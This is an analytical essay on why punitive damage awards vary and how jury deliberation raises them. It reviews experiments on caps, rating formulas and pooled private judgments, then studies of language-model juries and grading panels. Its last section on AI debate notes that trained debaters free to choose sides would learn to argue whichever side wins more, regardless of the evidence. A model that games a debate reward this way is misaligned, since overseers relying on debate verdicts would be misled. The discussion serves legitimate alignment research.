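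The justices acknowledged that the studies undercut much of the criticism of punitive damages, since the median ratio was below 1 to 1 and awards were not clearly becoming more common. They were concerned about how widely awards varied, and cited the large standard deviation in jury awards and a finding that 14 percent of punitive awards in 2001 were more than four times the compensation. They conceded that such variation might be acceptable if it reflected careful judgments about different cases, but they cited the contrasting Alabama verdicts over BMW's repainted cars as evidence that it did not.

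The mock-jury experiments offered more direct evidence, because many juries had judged identical cases. In a footnote, the Court listed the 2002 book *Deliberating About Dollars* and two related articles, noted that Exxon had partly funded the research, and wrote "we decline to rely on it." The justices identified no error in the experiments. Hugh Young, a lawyer for a group that had filed a brief in the case, predicted that this would become the "great mystery footnote of the decade," according to the ABA Journal's *Souter's 'Great Mystery Footnote' Disses Exxon-Funded Research*.

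The Court then used the typical award to set a limit. It assumed that most juries and judges had made reasonable decisions and that most of the unreasonable awards were above the median ratio of about 0.65. It therefore concluded that 1 to 1 was a fair maximum for maritime cases like Exxon's, in which the defendant had been reckless but had not acted out of malice or greed. Such a limit would affect many awards if it applied to all cases. The Bureau of Justice Statistics found that punitive damages exceeded compensation in 39 percent of the 2001 trials that had them.

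Three of the researchers whose data the Court had used objected. Eisenberg, Heise and Wells (2010), in *Variability in Punitive Damages*, argued that the high and variable ratio resulted from failing to account for the compensatory award, the main variable that explains punitive awards. An invented rule shows how this can happen. Suppose every jury sets punitive damages at 100 times the square root of the compensation:

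| Compensation | Punitive award | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $1,000 | 10 |
| $10,000 | $10,000 | 1 |
| $1 million | $100,000 | 0.1 |

The ratios differ by a factor of 100, although anyone who knew the rule could predict every award exactly. In real data too, a single small compensatory award can greatly inflate both the mean and the standard deviation of the ratios. One Florida jury awarded $1 in compensation and $14,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 14,000.

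This is a good objection to the Court's statistic, but it doesn't show that awards are predictable. The range from $10,000 to $6.5 million in the 1997 data is for cases with the same compensation, so differences in compensation can't explain it. The records don't show how much of the range comes from the defendants' conduct and how much from the jury.

Jeffrey Fisher, who represented the plaintiffs before the Supreme Court, also saw the decision as a response to unpredictability. In *The Exxon Valdez Case and Regularizing Punishment* (2009), he wrote that the justices were troubled less by the size of awards than by their apparent unpredictability.

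### Punitive awards since 2008

The argument over punitive damages has continued since the Exxon decision. McMichael and Viscusi (2022) argue that the U.S. Supreme Court's decisions reveal a largely ignored goal of making award amounts predictable. Viscusi, a co-author of the 2002 book, has long criticized these awards.

The Institute for Legal Reform (2023), part of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argues that courts apply the constitutional limits inconsistently and defer too readily to juries that award very large amounts. The Chamber represents businesses that may have to pay such awards. That isn't a reason to reject the institute's list of cases, but the list includes only "outsized" awards, so it can't show how juries usually behave.

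Very large awards may still follow the general pattern. Eisenberg combined ordinary state-court verdicts with two collections of very large awards and found that the large ones fit the pattern well. In the combined data, the compensatory award explained more than half of the variance in the punitive award, and neither kind of award had increased over time. That percentage may be higher partly because the added cases included enormous compensatory awards, and a wider range of compensation usually strengthens a correlation.

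In February 2026, a federal jury awarded a woman $75,000 in compensation and $5 million in punitive damages, a ratio of about 67 to 1. The Ohio Employer Law Blog's *When does $5,000,000 not equal $5,000,000?* (2026) predicted that the courts would almost certainly reduce the punitive award. A ratio of 9 to 1, the highest single-digit ratio, would cut it to $675,000.

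## Which ways of asking and combining judgments work better?

Lawmakers have mostly tried to control punitive damages by limiting the amounts. Robbennolt argues that this addresses the wrong problem, since jurors' main difficulty may be turning their outrage into dollars. Other remedies would change the question jurors answer or how their answers become a single verdict.

### Ratings converted into dollars

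Punishment ratings were much more predictable than dollar awards in Phoenix, so a court could ask the jury only for a rating and convert it into dollars with a fixed formula. Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade discussed this idea in the 1990s. The formula could come from experts or from a survey of the population.

Suppose a state surveys several hundred residents about a set of injury cases against a company that makes $150 million a year. Some of them rate how severely to punish the company, from 0 to 8, and others name a dollar amount. The median award turns out to double with each extra point, so the state adopts this rule for any rating above zero:

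award = $25,000 × 2^rating

| Jury's rating | Award |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 2 | $100,000 |
| 4 | $400,000 |
| 5 | $800,000 |
| 6 | $1.6 million |
| 8 | $6.4 million |

Two juries that both choose a 5 would now award $800,000, even if one would have named $200,000 and the other $20 million. A jury that chose a 6 would award twice as much. Juries could still disagree about how severe the punishment should be, but they would no longer decide how many dollars a given level of severity is worth.

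Discussion would still affect the awards, because ratings also shift. In the five Phoenix cases with the highest awards, the average rating rose by 0.3 points. Under this rule, that would raise an award by about 23 percent, whereas the actual dollar awards became about five times as large. In the computer-radiation case, the average rating fell by 0.63 points, which would cut the award by about a third. A steeper formula would make these effects larger. If each point multiplied the award by ten, a rise of 0.3 points would double it.

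Experts may not choose better dollar amounts than jurors do. *Punitive Damage Decision Making* (2002) compared jury-eligible citizens with trial court judges and found that their punitive awards were similar in size and variability. Replacing each jury with a judge might therefore do little to make awards more consistent. A published table would make them more consistent no matter who wrote it, because every court would use the same one.

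A survey would produce a stable median, but the people who answer it have no modulus either, so the general level of awards would be partly arbitrary. The state would also have to decide how much to adjust awards for the defendant's wealth. If jurors learned the dollar amount for each rating, some might pick an amount first and then give the matching rating, which would bring back the original problem.

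### Comparison cases and typical awards

Another remedy lets the jury set the dollar amount but gives it a reference point, or modulus, such as the awards in similar cases. If a juror knows that most awards for a certain kind of conduct fall between $50,000 and $800,000, and considers this company's conduct worse than usual, the juror can choose a figure near the top of that range.

Robbennolt describes an experiment by Saks and colleagues (1997) that compared several forms of this guidance. Students read about an injury and awarded compensation for pain and suffering. Some learned the average award in similar cases, others the range that contained 80 percent of awards, others both, and others a set of example awards. The table shows which kinds of guidance made awards less variable.

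| Guidance | Mild injury | Moderate injury | Severe injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average award | No effect | Less variable | No effect |
| Range of 80 percent of awards | No effect | Less variable | Less variable |
| Average and range | No effect | Less variable | Less variable |
| Example awards | No effect | Less variable | Less variable |

The average may have failed for severe injuries because jurors can't infer from it how much higher an award can go in a bad case. The experiment concerned compensation, so it is only indirect evidence about punishment. But jurors lack a reference point for both kinds of award, and the participants in Austin agreed fairly well on which cases deserved more punishment, which is the judgment that comparing cases requires. Robbennolt cites similar evidence that law students could rank injuries by severity and judge with reasonable reliability how much compensation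 each injury deserved relative to the others.

The choice of cases could introduce bias. If lawyers chose them, each side would look for the most helpful awards, and cases with published opinions are not typical of all cases. Robbennolt mentions a proposal for pain and suffering damages in which a legislature or court would write a standard set of scenarios in advance. Judges can also make the comparison themselves after the verdict. In *Geressy v. Digital Equipment* (1997), Judge Weinstein analyzed awards in comparable cases to decide whether the jury's awards departed too far from reasonable compensation.

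Comparison awards also carry forward any errors in the earlier verdicts. If those verdicts came from juries that deliberated, they already include any severity shift. Jurors who see them may write down higher private amounts, and discussion could then raise the verdict again. Suppose the typical award is $1 million and discussion adds 20 percent to the amount jurors favored beforehand. If each new group of jurors starts from the previous typical award, the typical award will pass $2 million after four rounds. A range might limit this growth by discouraging awards above its upper end, and a court could prevent it by keeping the reference awards fixed.

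### Caps

A cap limits the highest awards. Many states set the cap using both a fixed amount and a multiple of the compensation. In 2000, for example, North Carolina's limit was three times the compensation or $250,000, whichever was greater. Critics object that such limits don't reflect how badly the defendant behaved, since a vicious act may do little damage.

If jurors know about a cap, it can also raise awards by acting as an anchor, a figure that pulls people's estimates toward it. In the experiment by Saks and colleagues, a cap made compensation awards smaller and less variable when the injury was severe, but larger and more variable when it was less severe.

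Robbennolt and Christina Studebaker found a similar effect on punitive damages. In two studies, students set awards in a personal injury case under caps of different sizes. Higher caps led to larger and more variable awards. When the cap was well above what people typically awarded without one, awards were larger and more variable than with no cap. Other researchers found that relatively low caps reduced awards, so a cap's effect depends on how it compares with what jurors would have awarded without it. Robbennolt points out that most real awards are low or moderate, so even a moderate cap may be high for many cases.

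At least nine states barred courts from telling jurors about their caps when Robbennolt reviewed the law in 2002. This prevents the cap from acting as an anchor only if no juror has heard of it. A juror who misremembers the cap may give the others a false anchor, which may differ from jury to jury.

Caps can affect settlements too. Linda Babcock and Greg Pogarsky had students negotiate as plaintiffs and defendants in a case where the plaintiff had asked for $1 million. Without a cap, the average settlement was $490,000. A cap of $250,000 lowered settlement amounts and made settlement slightly more likely. In a second study, a cap of $1 million made settlement less likely, because it raised the plaintiffs' predictions of the award more than the defendants'.

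The evidence from real courts is mixed. Eisenberg and colleagues compared trials in 45 counties in 1996 and found that juries in states with and without caps did not differ significantly in how often they awarded punitive damages or how much they awarded. Some studies of medical malpractice found that caps reduced awards, but another found higher awards in Indiana, which had a cap, than in Michigan and Ohio, which did not. States that adopt caps may differ from other states in other ways, so only the experiments can isolate the effect of an anchor, and their participants were students reading short cases.

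### Help with choosing a number

Valerie Hans, a law professor, and Valerie Reyna, a psychologist, have studied how jurors decide how much money to award for an injury. In their theory, jurors first decide whether the plaintiff deserves any money, then whether the amount should be low, medium or high. Hans and Reyna call this rough meaning of an amount its gist. Jurors then look for a number that seems to fit the gist.

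With Rebecca Helm, they tested the theory on 154 people who set compensation for pain and suffering. Some participants saw a large or small figure that was meaningful in the context of the award, and others saw a large or small figure that wasn't. The large meaningful figure raised awards and the small one lowered them, but awards didn't differ significantly between the large and small meaningless figures. In the group's earlier experiments, even irrelevant amounts had some influence, but less consistently than meaningful ones.

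This suggests that a court could help jurors by relating dollars to something they understand. The company in each Phoenix case made a profit of $100–200 million a year, or about $410,000 a day at the middle of that range. The median jury's $4 million award in *Glover* was about ten days' profit. A juror who had thought of $4 million as a crushing or trivial penalty might reconsider after seeing that comparison.

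But the choice of comparison also affects the award. The $2.7 million verdict against McDonald's equaled about two days of the company's coffee sales, a measure the plaintiff's lawyer had suggested. The same sum looks much larger next to the victim's medical bills. Research on gist explains why both comparisons would influence jurors, but it can't establish which one a court should give them.

Polinsky and Shavell proposed more mechanical jury instructions. Jurors choose one amount that would deter the defendant and another that would punish it, then set an award between the two. To find the deterrence amount, they estimate the chance that the defendant would escape liability, look up a multiplier in a table and apply it to the compensation. If the harm is $100,000 and the chance of escape is 75 percent, the multiplier is four and total damages should be $400,000.

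Viscusi tried these instructions on jury-eligible adults and gave them the probability of escape. Only 15 percent calculated the deterrence amount correctly, although 76 percent gave a final award between their own two figures. Viscusi concluded that most were unwilling to follow the instructions, because many of those who got it wrong had college or professional degrees. Robbennolt notes that they could also have misread the table, used the wrong figures or made arithmetic mistakes.

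The instructions also didn't explain why a low chance of being caught should increase the penalty, and an explanation might have helped. In an experiment by Diamond and Casper, jurors awarded less in compensatory damages when they knew the court would triple the award. Telling them to ignore the tripling did not restore the awards, but also explaining why they should led to significantly higher awards. In another experiment, an explanation did not help jurors disregard inadmissible evidence. Explanations may work better when jurors have misunderstood a rule's purpose than when they think the rule is wrong, and many people seem to think it is wrong to base punishment on the odds of detection.

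### Pooling private judgments

These remedies all change the question, but a court could instead change how it combines the answers, for instance by taking the median of the jurors' private amounts. Discussion could not raise such an award, and in Phoenix the awards of these statistical juries varied much less than those of juries that deliberated. The court could also include more people cheaply, since they would not have to meet.

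Without discussion, though, jurors would not hear each other's reasons or correct each other's mistakes. Viscusi used statistical juries to assess his participants' deterrence calculations, and the medians were often wrong. Robbennolt doubts that real juries would have done as badly, because groups are good at recognizing a correct answer once a member proposes it. Suppose two of six jurors correctly calculate $400,000 and the other four forget to use the multiplier and write $100,000. The median is $100,000, but in a discussion either of the two could quickly show the others their mistake.

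A compromise is to have jurors write down a private judgment, discuss the case, and then write down a second private judgment. The median of the second judgments would be the verdict, so jurors could change their minds without having to agree. In 1973, David Gustafson and colleagues asked participants to estimate probabilities and compared this method with free discussion, individuals working separately, and groups whose members saw one another's estimates but did not talk. The groups that estimated, talked and estimated again were the most accurate.

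Joaquin Navajas and colleagues tested a different way of combining judgments with more than 5,000 people at an event in Buenos Aires. Participants answered factual questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, first alone and then in groups of five that tried to agree. The average of just four groups' answers was more accurate than the average of all the initial individual answers. Pooling the verdicts of several small groups can therefore keep some of the benefit of discussion without relying on any one group.

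These experiments suggest that some discussion helps, but they used questions with known answers. A second private estimate of the tower's height can be checked against the true height. Punitive awards have no such standard, so the experiments don't show whether the earlier or the later median deserves more weight.

Recording jurors' private judgments before and after deliberation would at least show how discussion had affected the award. Suppose six jurors have a private median of $350,000 before they talk and $550,000 afterward, and then agree on $1 million. Of the $650,000 increase, $200,000 reflects changes of mind and $450,000 comes from reaching a joint verdict. A judge could treat the two parts differently, because jurors who still privately prefer $550,000 have not endorsed $1 million in the same way.

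A trial could also have jurors discuss some questions and answer others privately. They could discuss what the company knew, what the judge's instructions require and whether someone has multiplied correctly, because one juror can often show another to be mistaken on those points. They could then privately rate how severe the punishment should be, and the court could convert the median rating into dollars. The boundary between the two kinds of question isn't always clear. Whether a company was reckless, for example, depends both on what it knew and on how much risk people think is acceptable.

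### Consistent awards that are wrong

A more consistent method isn't necessarily better. If a state fined every company $10,000 for any reckless injury, the penalty would be predictable, but a large company could treat it as a minor cost of doing business. Random errors partly cancel out over many cases, while an error in a conversion table affects every case in the same direction. The state could correct that error more easily than it could correct thousands of separate verdicts, but only if it could recognize it. It could assess deterrence by checking whether companies had become more careful, but to assess retribution it would have little to consult except the moral judgments of people like the jurors.

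Courts also have other reasons for using juries. Hans opens an article on damage awards by quoting a court that said the amount should be left to a jury because there are "no scales in which to weigh human suffering". On this view, a jury judges the facts of one case by its community's sense of what an injury is worth. Hans was responding to the law professor Jason Solomon, who had questioned how effectively the civil jury works as a political institution.

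The remedies interfere with this role to different degrees. Comparison cases leave the jury free to depart from earlier awards. A conversion formula lets the jury decide how severe the punishment should be but not the dollar amount. Taking the median of the amounts jurors choose privately counts every juror's opinion, but a juror who wants to award $5 million no longer has to explain that figure to one who wants to award nothing.

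## Do groups of language models shift and scatter in the same way?

Language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Researchers can build a jury from several models, or several copies of one, by giving each a role and letting it read what the others write. They can cheaply put the same case to many groups and record every member's private answer before the discussion. Developers also use panels of models to grade other AI systems' answers, and some let the graders debate before settling on a score.

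The human experiments compared verdicts with the median private judgment and tested whether separate groups agreed about the same case and whether discussion removed a bias. Studies from 2025 and 2026 offer some evidence on all three for groups of language models, mostly from tasks other than damages.

### Simulated jurors

The largest of these studies, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026), tested how a defendant's statement in court affects simulated jurors, who did not deliberate. It used 500 invented criminal cases, 20 models and 12 juror profiles ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal. An expert scored the severity of each possible charge from 0 (not guilty) to 15. Each case had two versions of the defendant, one who fitted a common stereotype and one who contradicted it, and the jurors judged each version with and without a statement.

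The statement usually made no difference to the verdict's severity. On average it lowered severity for five models and raised it for fifteen, by at most 0.6 points. Jurors tended to be more lenient toward defendants whose backgrounds matched their own politics. Wu did not simulate group discussion, so the results can't show whether discussion would produce a severity shift among these jurors.

Other research also questioned simulated jurors one at a time. *LLMs as Simulated Jurors*, by Sun, Zappala and colleagues, repeated a human mock-jury experiment with GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now old. According to NYU Shanghai's *Large Language Models as Jurors*, the models convicted less readily than people did, and their verdicts varied less. Commercial products may be less consistent. Holland & Hart's *Should AI Jurors Assess Your Case* quotes a 2025 analysis by Schweitzer and Salerno,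 who found that the predictions of AI mock jurors differed from human decisions, from one another and "even within themselves".

Ersoz (2026), in *12 Angry AI Agents*, ran juries in which twelve copies of one model played the jurors in the film *12 Angry Men*. In the film, a lone juror who favors acquittal gradually persuades the other eleven. Of 18 juries, nine with GPT-4o and nine with Llama-4-Scout, 17 hung and one acquitted. Twelve of the juries started with the film's vote of eleven to one for conviction, and all twelve hung. Human juries usually follow a majority that large.

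The instructions may explain much of this deadlock. Each copy received a personality, a set of biases and key arguments, so a juror that refused to change its vote was also playing its assigned role well. Adding an instruction to weigh all the evidence fairly raised the average number of vote changes per jury from two to six with Llama-4-Scout, but had no effect with GPT-4o. Ersoz attributes the difference to heavier training on human feedback in GPT-4o. The comparison can't establish that, because the two models differ in many other ways. Both models are also old by now.

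UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes a jury of ChatGPT, Claude and Grok that unanimously acquitted a teenager of robbery. The case was based on a real one in which the judge had found the defendant guilty. This was a single demonstration, so it can't show how another such jury would have decided.

### Movement from the starting point

Liu, Shang and colleagues tested for group polarization directly in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models* (2026) and found none. They gave four agents, which are copies of a model in a simulation, starting ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from −3 to +3, so the mean and median were both 1.5. The agents discussed a question until they agreed, and then each gave a new rating.

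Research on human groups predicts that a group leaning this way would move closer to +3. Over 24 runs with three different models, the average rating moved by −0.09, which could easily be due to chance. Most groups seem to have compromised, since the final average was between 1 and 2 in 21 of the runs. In another version, the researchers told each agent that it preferred saying what it thought to taking a middle position. The agents then talked two and a half times as much, but their ratings stayed near the middle.

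One weakness of this test is that the researchers assigned the starting ratings. An agent assigned a 3 didn't reach that rating by reasoning about the question, so it may have no strong arguments for it. If human groups polarize mainly because members hear new arguments, this design could miss the effect.

Moral dilemmas gave a different result. *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One* (Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues, 2025) tested six models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3. Each model rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it was to break a moral rule for the greater good, first alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself. The groups discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment.

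In dilemmas about directly harming one person to save several, such as pushing someone to their death, groups found the harm more acceptable than single models did. The estimated odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high in groups. When the harm was indirect, such as flipping a switch, discussion made no significant difference. All six models shifted the same way on direct harm, though GPT-4.1's shift was significant only in groups of three.

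Discussion can therefore shift model groups consistently in one direction on one kind of question but not on another. However, Keshmirian and colleagues compared average ratings, while the Phoenix researchers compared each jury with the median of its own members. The reason for the shift is also unclear. Keshmirian and colleagues report that groups became more impartial overall, but their separate estimates for five of the six models are in the opposite direction.

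The result most like a severity shift comes from grading. In *Beyond Consensus*, Song, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models score Korean essays and summaries of articles from 1 to 5. In the main condition, one copy of a model had instructions to be strict and another to be lenient. Each copy scored the text alone, then the two exchanged scores and reasons for four rounds. The final score was the average of their last two scores. The table shows mean scores across six models.

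| Who graded | Essays | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.49 | 4.29 |
| One neutral judge | 3.35 | 3.94 |
| One strict judge | 2.73 | 3.67 |
| Two neutral judges, after discussion | 3.25 | 3.96 |
| Strict and lenient judges, after discussion | 2.90 | 3.83 |
| Strict and lenient judges who saw reasons but not scores | 2.77 | 3.67 |

Song and colleagues report that the final scores of strict and lenient pairs were well below the midpoint (which is also the median) of the scores the two roles gave alone, so the strict judge had more than half of the influence. Scores from pairs of neutral judges fell slightly on essays and rose slightly on summaries, which suggests that discussion alone did not make scores harsher.

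The strict judge may have had an advantage in argument, because it is easier to point to a fault in an essay than to prove it has none. That would resemble the rhetorical asymmetry proposed for juries. The strict instructions may also have been more forceful than the lenient ones. Seeing the strict judge's low numbers doesn't seem to have caused the drop, since scores fell further when the judges saw only each other's reasons. The models were GPT-4o-mini and five fairly small open models, so stronger ones might behave differently.

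Model groups may also drift toward the answer the model would give by itself. In *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), agents started with different evidence and positions, and after discussion the majority's position matched the model's direct answer about 65 to 76 percent of the time. Assigning different opinions to copies of a model may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

### Agreement within a group and between groups

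*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) compared groups of language models with human groups. In the original experiment, people had to decide which of four cards to turn over to test a rule, a logic puzzle that most people get wrong. They answered alone and then discussed the puzzle online. Shao recreated 100 of these groups with one agent for each person, and started each agent from that person's first answer. The agents were all DeepSeek-V4-Flash, in either its ordinary chat mode or a reasoning mode.

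The agents agreed far more often than the people had. About a fifth of the people never posted a message, which makes the comparison harder, so Shao looked separately at the 45 human groups in which everyone had posted. All members ended with the same answer in 51 percent of those groups, compared with 85 percent of the matching agent groups in chat mode and 96 percent in reasoning mode.

Shao also replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", so that the models couldn't rely on having seen the famous puzzle. The next table covers all 100 groups. The figures for people are lower partly because they include the silent members' unchanged answers.

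| Groups | All agreed on the right answer | All agreed on the same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| People, original puzzle | 11% | 13% |
| Chat mode, original puzzle | 54% | 32% |
| Reasoning mode, original puzzle | 84% | 12% |
| Chat mode, reworded puzzle | 37% | 43% |
| Reasoning mode, reworded puzzle | 25% | 74% |

On the original puzzle, agreement in reasoning mode was a good sign that the answer was right. On the reworded one, groups in the same mode agreed almost every time but were usually wrong, so you could not tell from the level of agreement alone whether an answer was right.

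Part of the reason may be that agents give more weight to what others say. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) finds that models change their answers in line with their peers' more than people do. This isn't true of every task, as the hung juries in Ersoz's experiment show. Shao mentions a subjective task on which model groups agreed too little.

However, groups whose members agree can still differ from one another. None of these studies appears to have used agents that formed their own views to repeat the Phoenix comparison between deliberating and statistical juries.

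The experiment by Liu and colleagues allows a partial comparison. Every group started with the same four ratings, so the median without discussion would always have been 1.5. After discussion, the shifts had a standard deviation of 0.56 points. Discussion therefore made the results less predictable, but only because the researchers had removed all variation at the start. Some of the spread came from differences between the three models and between the wordings of the instructions.

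### Why copies are not independent jurors

Unlike six human jurors, who have lived different lives, six copies of a language model have the same training. The copies differ only in their instructions and in the random sampling of their words. If the training has led to a mistake, all six are likely to make it.

In Shao's experiment, 91 percent of the groups in reasoning mode ended with identical answers when the agents couldn't see one another's messages, even though the agents had started from different people's beliefs. When they could see the messages, the figure was 100 percent. In chat mode, seeing messages raised the figure from 31 to 87 percent, so discussion produced most of the agreement there.

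Using different models helps less than one might expect. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, examined ten model judges and found that the average correlation between their errors was 0.21. If n judges have errors with an average correlation of r, they provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. For the ten judges this is 10 / 2.89, or about 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a higher correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2. However many judges a developer adds, the number can't exceed 1/r, which is 4.8 for the first panel and 2.6 for the second.

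All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items in that study. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were even more strongly correlated among the most accurate judges, including judges from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but have a larger proportion of them in common.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that when a judge model would give the same wrong answer as the model it is grading, it marks that answer as correct. As a result, judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially those from the same company or family. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different kind of automated grader.

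These panels did not deliberate, so they resemble statistical juries. But pooling judgments cancels only the errors that differ between jurors, so with copies of one model, the median mostly matches what a single copy would award. For example, suppose a model's training leads every copy to treat $100,000 as the price of one point of punishment. A hundred juries of these copies might award nearly the same amount, but only because they all use the same dollar unit, so their agreement would not be evidence that the unit is right.

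### Planted and known biases

In their grading experiment, Song and colleagues biased a judge by instructing it to be strict, and discussion removed only part of the bias. On essays, a strict judge working alone scored 0.61 points lower than a neutral one. After discussion with a lenient judge, the pair still scored 0.45 points lower. Averaging the strict judge's score with a neutral judge's would have halved the bias, to about 0.31.

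*Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined biases that models already have. Model judges compared two answers to a question and debated the verdict with a critic. The researchers varied things that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the answers, the length of one answer, or a claim that most people preferred it. All the agents saw the same change, much as all jurors hear the same request from a lawyer.

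Debate made the verdicts easier to influence. When the judge and critic were copies of a 32-billion-parameter model, changing the order of the answers altered 23 percent of verdicts before the debate and 30 percent after one round. Two more rounds didn't lower that figure. But the researchers had encouraged the critic to disagree, and their measure counts every changed verdict. Some of the increase may therefore reflect verdicts becoming less stable in general rather than a stronger preference for whichever answer comes first.

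Other arrangements worked better. Bias fell when a separate model read several independent verdicts and then wrote its own. It also fell when the debate included a participant that did not share the others' bias and used a method that removes the effect of order.

When a question has a right answer, discussion among models can also do better than majority voting, even if most of the group starts out wrong. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) presents a mathematical model, based on how often an agent is right by itself and how often it withholds a differing opinion, in which this can happen if agents rarely hold back. The instructions affected how often agents held back, which may be another reason why results vary so much between experiments.

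### Open-ended dollar awards

No published experiment appears to have asked language models to deliberate on an open-ended dollar award and compared the result with the amounts they chose privately. Commercial services may have come close. For the Defense describes AI jurors that could interact much like a real jury, but the description is promotional and doesn't measure how discussion affects an award.

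Researchers have mainly studied how well language models predict amounts of money. *How Much is a Human Right Worth?* (2026) tests how closely models can predict the European Court of Human Rights' awards for non-financial harm. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026), a model acts as the judge in a staged civil trial and still has difficulty reasoning about amounts. A model could do well on either task by learning what courts usually award, so good performance would not show how a group of models would choose an amount without that guide.

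The experiments with discussion used votes, puzzle answers or ratings with a fixed top and bottom. In Phoenix, discussion changed dollar awards far more than ratings, so a study that collected only ratings would have missed most of the effect. Copies of a model might shift their dollar awards very little if they all start from nearly the same amount, or a great deal if they can argue as easily as jurors that a rich company can afford to pay more.

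## What follows for training AI systems on group verdicts?

A developer can use a panel's verdict on a question of values to train an AI system in three main ways. The verdict can be a number for the system to match, such as an award of $1 million. It can be a choice between two answers, and the system learns to rank them the same way. In AI debate, it can decide which of two arguing systems earns the reward. Researchers have measured the severity shift only in human juries, so any account of how it would carry over into an AI system is an inference.

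### Verdicts as numbers to match

Suppose a developer trains a model to propose punitive awards, using verdicts from many six-person panels. With enough panels, the random differences between verdicts average out, but the model's predictions still include the increase caused by discussion, because discussion raises most of the awards.

If the panels behaved like the Phoenix juries, the model would predict awards about five times as large as individuals wanted in the cases with the highest awards, but only 20% larger in the cases with the lowest. Dividing every prediction by the same number wouldn't correct this. Without a record of the amount each person privately wanted, the developer wouldn't know that discussion had raised the awards.

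Awards from deliberating juries were also about 1.6 times as spread out on a logarithmic scale as those from statistical juries, so a developer would need about 2.5 times as many panels to estimate the typical award with the same precision. If the developer trains on raw dollars, this scatter also raises the predictions, because a model that minimizes squared error learns the mean. If awards are lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the mean is e^(σ²/2) times the median, where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithms. The Phoenix multipliers imply a σ of about 1.535 for deliberating juries and 0.964 for statistical juries, so the means would be about 3.2 and 1.6 times the medians.

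Developers usually collect ratings on a fixed scale or choices between answers, not open-ended sums. In the Phoenix study, discussion changed ratings much less than it changed dollar awards. The dollar results are most relevant to systems that must set an amount with no upper limit, such as a fine or a compensation payment. Even for those systems, a developer could conclude only that the model proposes more than the panel members privately wanted, not that it proposes too much.

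### Verdicts as preferences

To train on preferences, a developer asks people which of two answers is better and fits a reward model, which gives each answer a score. A common version assumes that

P(A is preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The data contain only the order within each pair, so multiplying every award by five would not change them. Using only the order seems to remove most of the severity shift. In Phoenix, the median verdicts of deliberating and statistical juries ranked the 15 cases similarly, with correlations of .88 for dollar awards and .98 for punishment ratings.

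Each of those medians came from about 27 juries, though, and a developer might collect only one verdict per case. Suppose one panel hears a case with a median award of $1 million, and another hears a worse case with a median of $2 million. Schkade and colleagues did not publish the chance that the milder case draws the higher award, but their multipliers allow an estimate. It assumes that awards are lognormal, that both cases have the spread measured for six-person deliberating juries, and that the two panels are independent.

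1. The logarithm of each award has a standard deviation of 1.535.
2. The difference between the two logarithms has a standard deviation of 1.535 × √2, or about 2.17.
3. The medians differ by a factor of two, and the natural logarithm of 2 is 0.693. That is 0.32 standard deviations.
4. About 37 percent of a bell curve lies more than 0.32 standard deviations below its center.

The milder case would therefore receive the higher award about 37 percent of the time. The table shows the same calculation for other gaps and for statistical juries.

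| Worse case's median ÷ milder case's median | Order reversed, deliberating juries | Order reversed, statistical juries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37% | 31% |
| 5 | 23% | 12% |
| 10 | 14% | 5% |

Each row assumes the same gap between medians for both kinds of jury, but discussion also changed the gaps. The typical award in the top five Phoenix cases was 2.0 times that in the middle five for individuals and 4.6 times for juries. With those gaps, statistical juries would reverse the order about 31 percent of the time and deliberating juries about 24 percent, so discussion may make some comparisons more reliable. Across all the cases, though, the extra scatter seems to outweigh this benefit, since an award from six deliberating jurors was only about as predictable as the pooled private amounts of two or three people.

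Random reversals weaken the training signal without pointing it in the wrong direction. If 25 separate pairs of panels judged the $1 million and $2 million cases, there would be about a 90 percent chance that most pairs ranked the cases in the same order as the medians. But that requires 50 panels for a single comparison.

An easier solution is to show both cases to the same panel and ask which deserves the heavier penalty, so the panel doesn't need to convert its judgment into dollars. This is also closer to how developers usually collect preferences, with one person comparing two answers.

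Discussion can still exaggerate how strong the preference is in these direct comparisons. If panels of six follow their majorities, a 60 percent preference for answer A among individuals becomes about 68 percent among panels. In the formula, 60 percent corresponds to a score difference of 0.41 and 68 percent to one of 0.77. A reward model trained on panel choices would rank the answers correctly but learn a gap almost twice as large as the one among individuals. This matters when the developer has to weigh the preference against others, such as when a blunt answer is more honest but less kind.

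### Verdicts in AI debate

The case for AI debate assumes that it is harder to lie convincingly than to refute a lie. If that holds, a judge who knows less than the debaters can still pick out the right answer. But on a question such as how severely to punish a company, both debaters may be sincere and accurate, so there may be no lie to refute. If people who argue for harsher punishment have a rhetorical advantage, the judge will favor that side whatever the facts of the case.

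How much harm this does depends on how the developer uses the decisions. Suppose two equally able systems debate whether an award should be high or low, and the high side wins 60 percent of the time.

- If each system argues both sides equally often, the advantage mostly cancels out, and training rewards the better debater.
- If the systems can choose a side, they win 60 percent of the time by arguing for a high award and 40 percent by arguing for a low one. Training will teach them to choose the high side.
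- If the developer treats the winning position as the answer and trains another system on it, 60 percent of those answers will favor the high award, even if the evidence is evenly balanced in every case.

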